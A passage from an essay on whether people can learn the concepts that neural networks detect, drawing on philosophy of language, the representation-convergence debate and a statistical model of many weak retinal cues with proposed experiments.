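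This argument applies poorly to an image network, which doesn't assert anything. Researchers can find out that a network responds to some feature by altering images and measuring its score, without crediting it with beliefs. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that even among speakers, the absence of untranslatable languages does not rule out alternative conceptual schemes. The argument still supports a smaller point, which is that researchers know a useful feature is there only because it goes with something they already understand, such as the patient's sex. "Whatever in this photograph raises the score for men" describes the feature in human terms, though someone could have that description and still be unable to recognise the feature in any eye.

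The media theorist Shane Denson used Davidson's argument against Fazi's later work on language models. Denson argues that people could not recognise a model's invented facts as errors unless the model's words referred to the same world as theirs. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that the error exists only for readers, since the model has merely produced a likely continuation. She denies that incommensurability makes truth relative or comparison impossible. Her Greek example supports her on comparison, because anyone can see that the diagonal is longer than the side. She also holds that the problem stems from a lack of common experience, not a failure of translation.

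Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, answers Davidson in more detail on behalf of Kuhn and Feyerabend. He argues that translation fails only between parts of a language, such as the special terms of two theories, and that people can discuss both sets of terms in the rest of the language. For example, the eighteenth-century chemists' term "dephlogisticated air" has no equivalent in modern chemistry, although it sometimes referred to oxygen. Sankey adds that understanding does not require translation. A child learns a first language without having another to translate it into, and an adult can pick up a foreign language by living among its speakers.

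His reply succeeds against Davidson, but it also undermines the claim that nobody could acquire a network's concepts. If people can learn an untranslatable term from examples, the way children learn words, then a feature can have no equivalent in human language and still be learnable. An argument that a feature is unlearnable must therefore rest on something other than the lack of a translation.

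### New words for what networks find

The computer scientist Been Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with some concepts shared, some found only in people and some found only in machines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin words for the concepts found only in machines. They think new words would also discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. For instance, if a unit in a language model responds to cheerful and gloomy sentences, researchers may call it a "sentiment" unit and overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

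Hewitt and colleagues tried this with a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent those words. One word stood for what people mean by a response of a certain length, and another for what people mean by varied responses. Using these words in instructions changed the model's responses as intended. Another word stood for the model's own standard of a good response, and they used it to explore that standard. Most of the demonstration therefore taught human concepts to a machine, which is the opposite of what the ophthalmologist needs.

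A name also does not teach anyone to recognise what it names, and Hewitt and colleagues say that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's condition that a learner, given some help, can take in only what is just beyond her present ability. The pathologists who learned the "tumour adipose feature" met this condition, since they already knew tumour cells and fat. So did the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess. But the chess researchers had kept only concepts that a second network could learn from examples, so their results show that some machine concepts are teachable but cannot show how many are not.

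Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be very long. They reply that people need short words to think and talk efficiently. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form the word "houseboat".

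### Will capable models come to share human concepts?

Network features and human concepts may converge without anyone trying to align them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, regardless of their design, their training data or whether they process pictures or text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation too, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more like brains. On this view, features for which people have no concept would be temporary.

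The evidence for convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can get higher scores without becoming more alike. Wider layers score higher by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the chance of a high score when researchers report only the best match. The team corrected for both effects by calculating the scores that unrelated representations would get. Most of the growth in overall measures, such as the CKA described earlier, then disappeared, but larger networks still matched more closely in which pictures they represented as nearest neighbours.

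These two kinds of agreement can come apart. Suppose two networks each place six pictures along a line:

```
             dog   cat   car   bus   rose   tulip
network A     0     1    10    11     20     21
network B    10    11     0     1     20     21
```

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the flowers, while network B puts the animals between the vehicles and the flowers. Their centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the two representations are overall, is only 0.25. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are close to each other.

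Researchers have not settled which hypothesis is right. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the signs of overall convergence, so some overall convergence may still exist. Part of the similarity may also have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their common design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar representations may partly reflect chance correlations, so they don't establish that the models have found one underlying reality.

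Even if all networks converged on the same concepts, people might not share them. Networks already tend to make the same errors as one another and different ones from people. If many networks of different designs detected a retinal feature that no ophthalmologist could see, the feature would be more likely to be real, but people would still lack the concept. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people in more tasks. That is possible, but people might still be able to learn from machines that surpass them, as the grandmasters did.

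### A feature with no short description

The most defensible reason to think that a feature could be unlearnable is that it might have no short description. Imagine 5,000 independent cues in a photograph of an eye, each a slight difference in brightness at some point, upward in men at some points and downward at others. Let each have a d′ of 0.03. Together they give a d′ of 0.03 × √5,000 = 2.12, about the same as Korot's network. A viewer who knew only some of the cues, and used those perfectly, would do much worse:

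| Cues used | d′ | Correct choices between two eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 2.12 | 93% |

Teaching people the ten best cues would not help much, because no cue is better than the rest. A teacher could still describe the cues briefly if their directions followed a rule, such as "brighter in men above the optic disc and darker below it". Otherwise, the teacher would have to list all 5,000.

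A counting argument shows that most such lists cannot be shortened much. Each cue has two possible directions, so there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ lists, and writing one out takes 5,000 binary digits. Fewer than 2⁴⁹⁹⁰ descriptions have under 4,990 digits, so fewer than one list in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten digits. Real features are unlikely to be random lists, however, since eyes grow by regular processes and engineers can remove most of a network's weights with little loss. The argument shows that features without a short description are possible, but it doesn't show that any network relies on one.

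A person could state the list and apply it, using the same evidence as the network. At ten seconds a cue, adding up 5,000 numbers for one photograph would take her about 14 hours. She could also name the total and reason about it, and she might discover, for example, that it rises with age. People already have concepts of this kind. A consumer price index combines the prices of many goods, and people who understand inflation do not keep the list of prices in mind. By Boge's modest standard, the total could be a good concept. But she would not grasp why these cues go together, and she could not look at an eye and see that the total was high.

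People may be able to see a network feature even if it has no short description. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out from a thousand similar faces. Radiologists respond to abnormal breast tissue in half a second without being able to say what they noticed. A feature that depends on a long list of cues can't be taught as a rule, but people may still learn it from examples if their visual system responds to the cues at all.

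Learning from examples would be slow, however. Suppose a computer is given the 5,000 places to measure but not the directions. It compares the average brightness at each place in men's and women's eyes, and uses the difference as that cue's weight. After n photographs, half of them of men, its d′ is about

D² / √(D² + 4p/n)

where D is the d′ of all the cues together and p is the number of cues. The term 4p/n comes from chance errors in the weights, which shrink as the number of photographs grows. With D = 2.12 and p = 5,000:

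| Photographs studied | d′ | Correct choices between two eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 1.77 | 89% |

After 50 photographs, the computer does little better than guessing, even though it has perfect memory and measures every cue exactly. A person's failure after 50 photographs would therefore not be evidence that the feature is unlearnable. Memory would be a more serious obstacle with 10,000 photographs, because the person would have to keep track of thousands of averages, though not necessarily consciously. Human memory is the best candidate for a limit that more teaching could not remove, but this is a conjecture that reasoning about networks cannot settle.

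The Vancouver network was trained on far fewer retinal photographs than Poplin's and was far less accurate, which is compatible with the networks relying on many weak cues. But this is weak evidence, because networks also need large training sets to learn features that are easy to describe.

### Telling a missing concept from an unlearnable one

People's failure to learn a feature cannot alone show that it is unlearnable, but it would be more informative if researchers had planted the feature themselves. They could make artificial images in which one, ten or 5,000 cues carry the same total d′. Each cue would be a difference in brightness, which human vision is known to detect. Researchers could train people on thousands of these images and compare them with the computer that averages. If people mastered the ten cues but stopped improving at a low level on the 5,000, while the computer learned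 both, the obstacle would be how thinly the evidence was spread. If people were still improving when the experiment ended, it would be too early to call the feature unlearnable.

Displaying the total as a grey square would separate two further explanations. People who could reason well about the squares but could not judge the total from the original images would have the concept and lack only the ability to see it in the images. If they could do neither, they might not have understood what the total was.

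People who did learn to sort the images would need another test, since sorting does not require a concept and their skill might be tied to the training images. Researchers could borrow from the experiments with Alex and ask them whether two unfamiliar images are alike in the planted feature when the images differ in colour or overall brightness. They could also strengthen the feature in an image without changing anything else and check whether the learner's answer changed.

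For a real network, researchers would first have to find out how long a description of the feature needs to be. They could try to predict the feature's scores from one named measurement, then ten, then a hundred, and see how much of the variation each set explains. If a few measurements explained nearly all of it, people would only have been missing the right description. If the share explained kept rising slowly even after thousands of measurements, the feature might have no short description.

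The length of a description depends on the available words, though. A full list of the pixels in the black and white texture described earlier would be very long, yet "every trio has an even number of white pixels" describes it completely. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every list, so a failed search doesn't prove that no shorter one exists. Researchers can at least report how much the best description so far explains, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for the colorectal cancer network.
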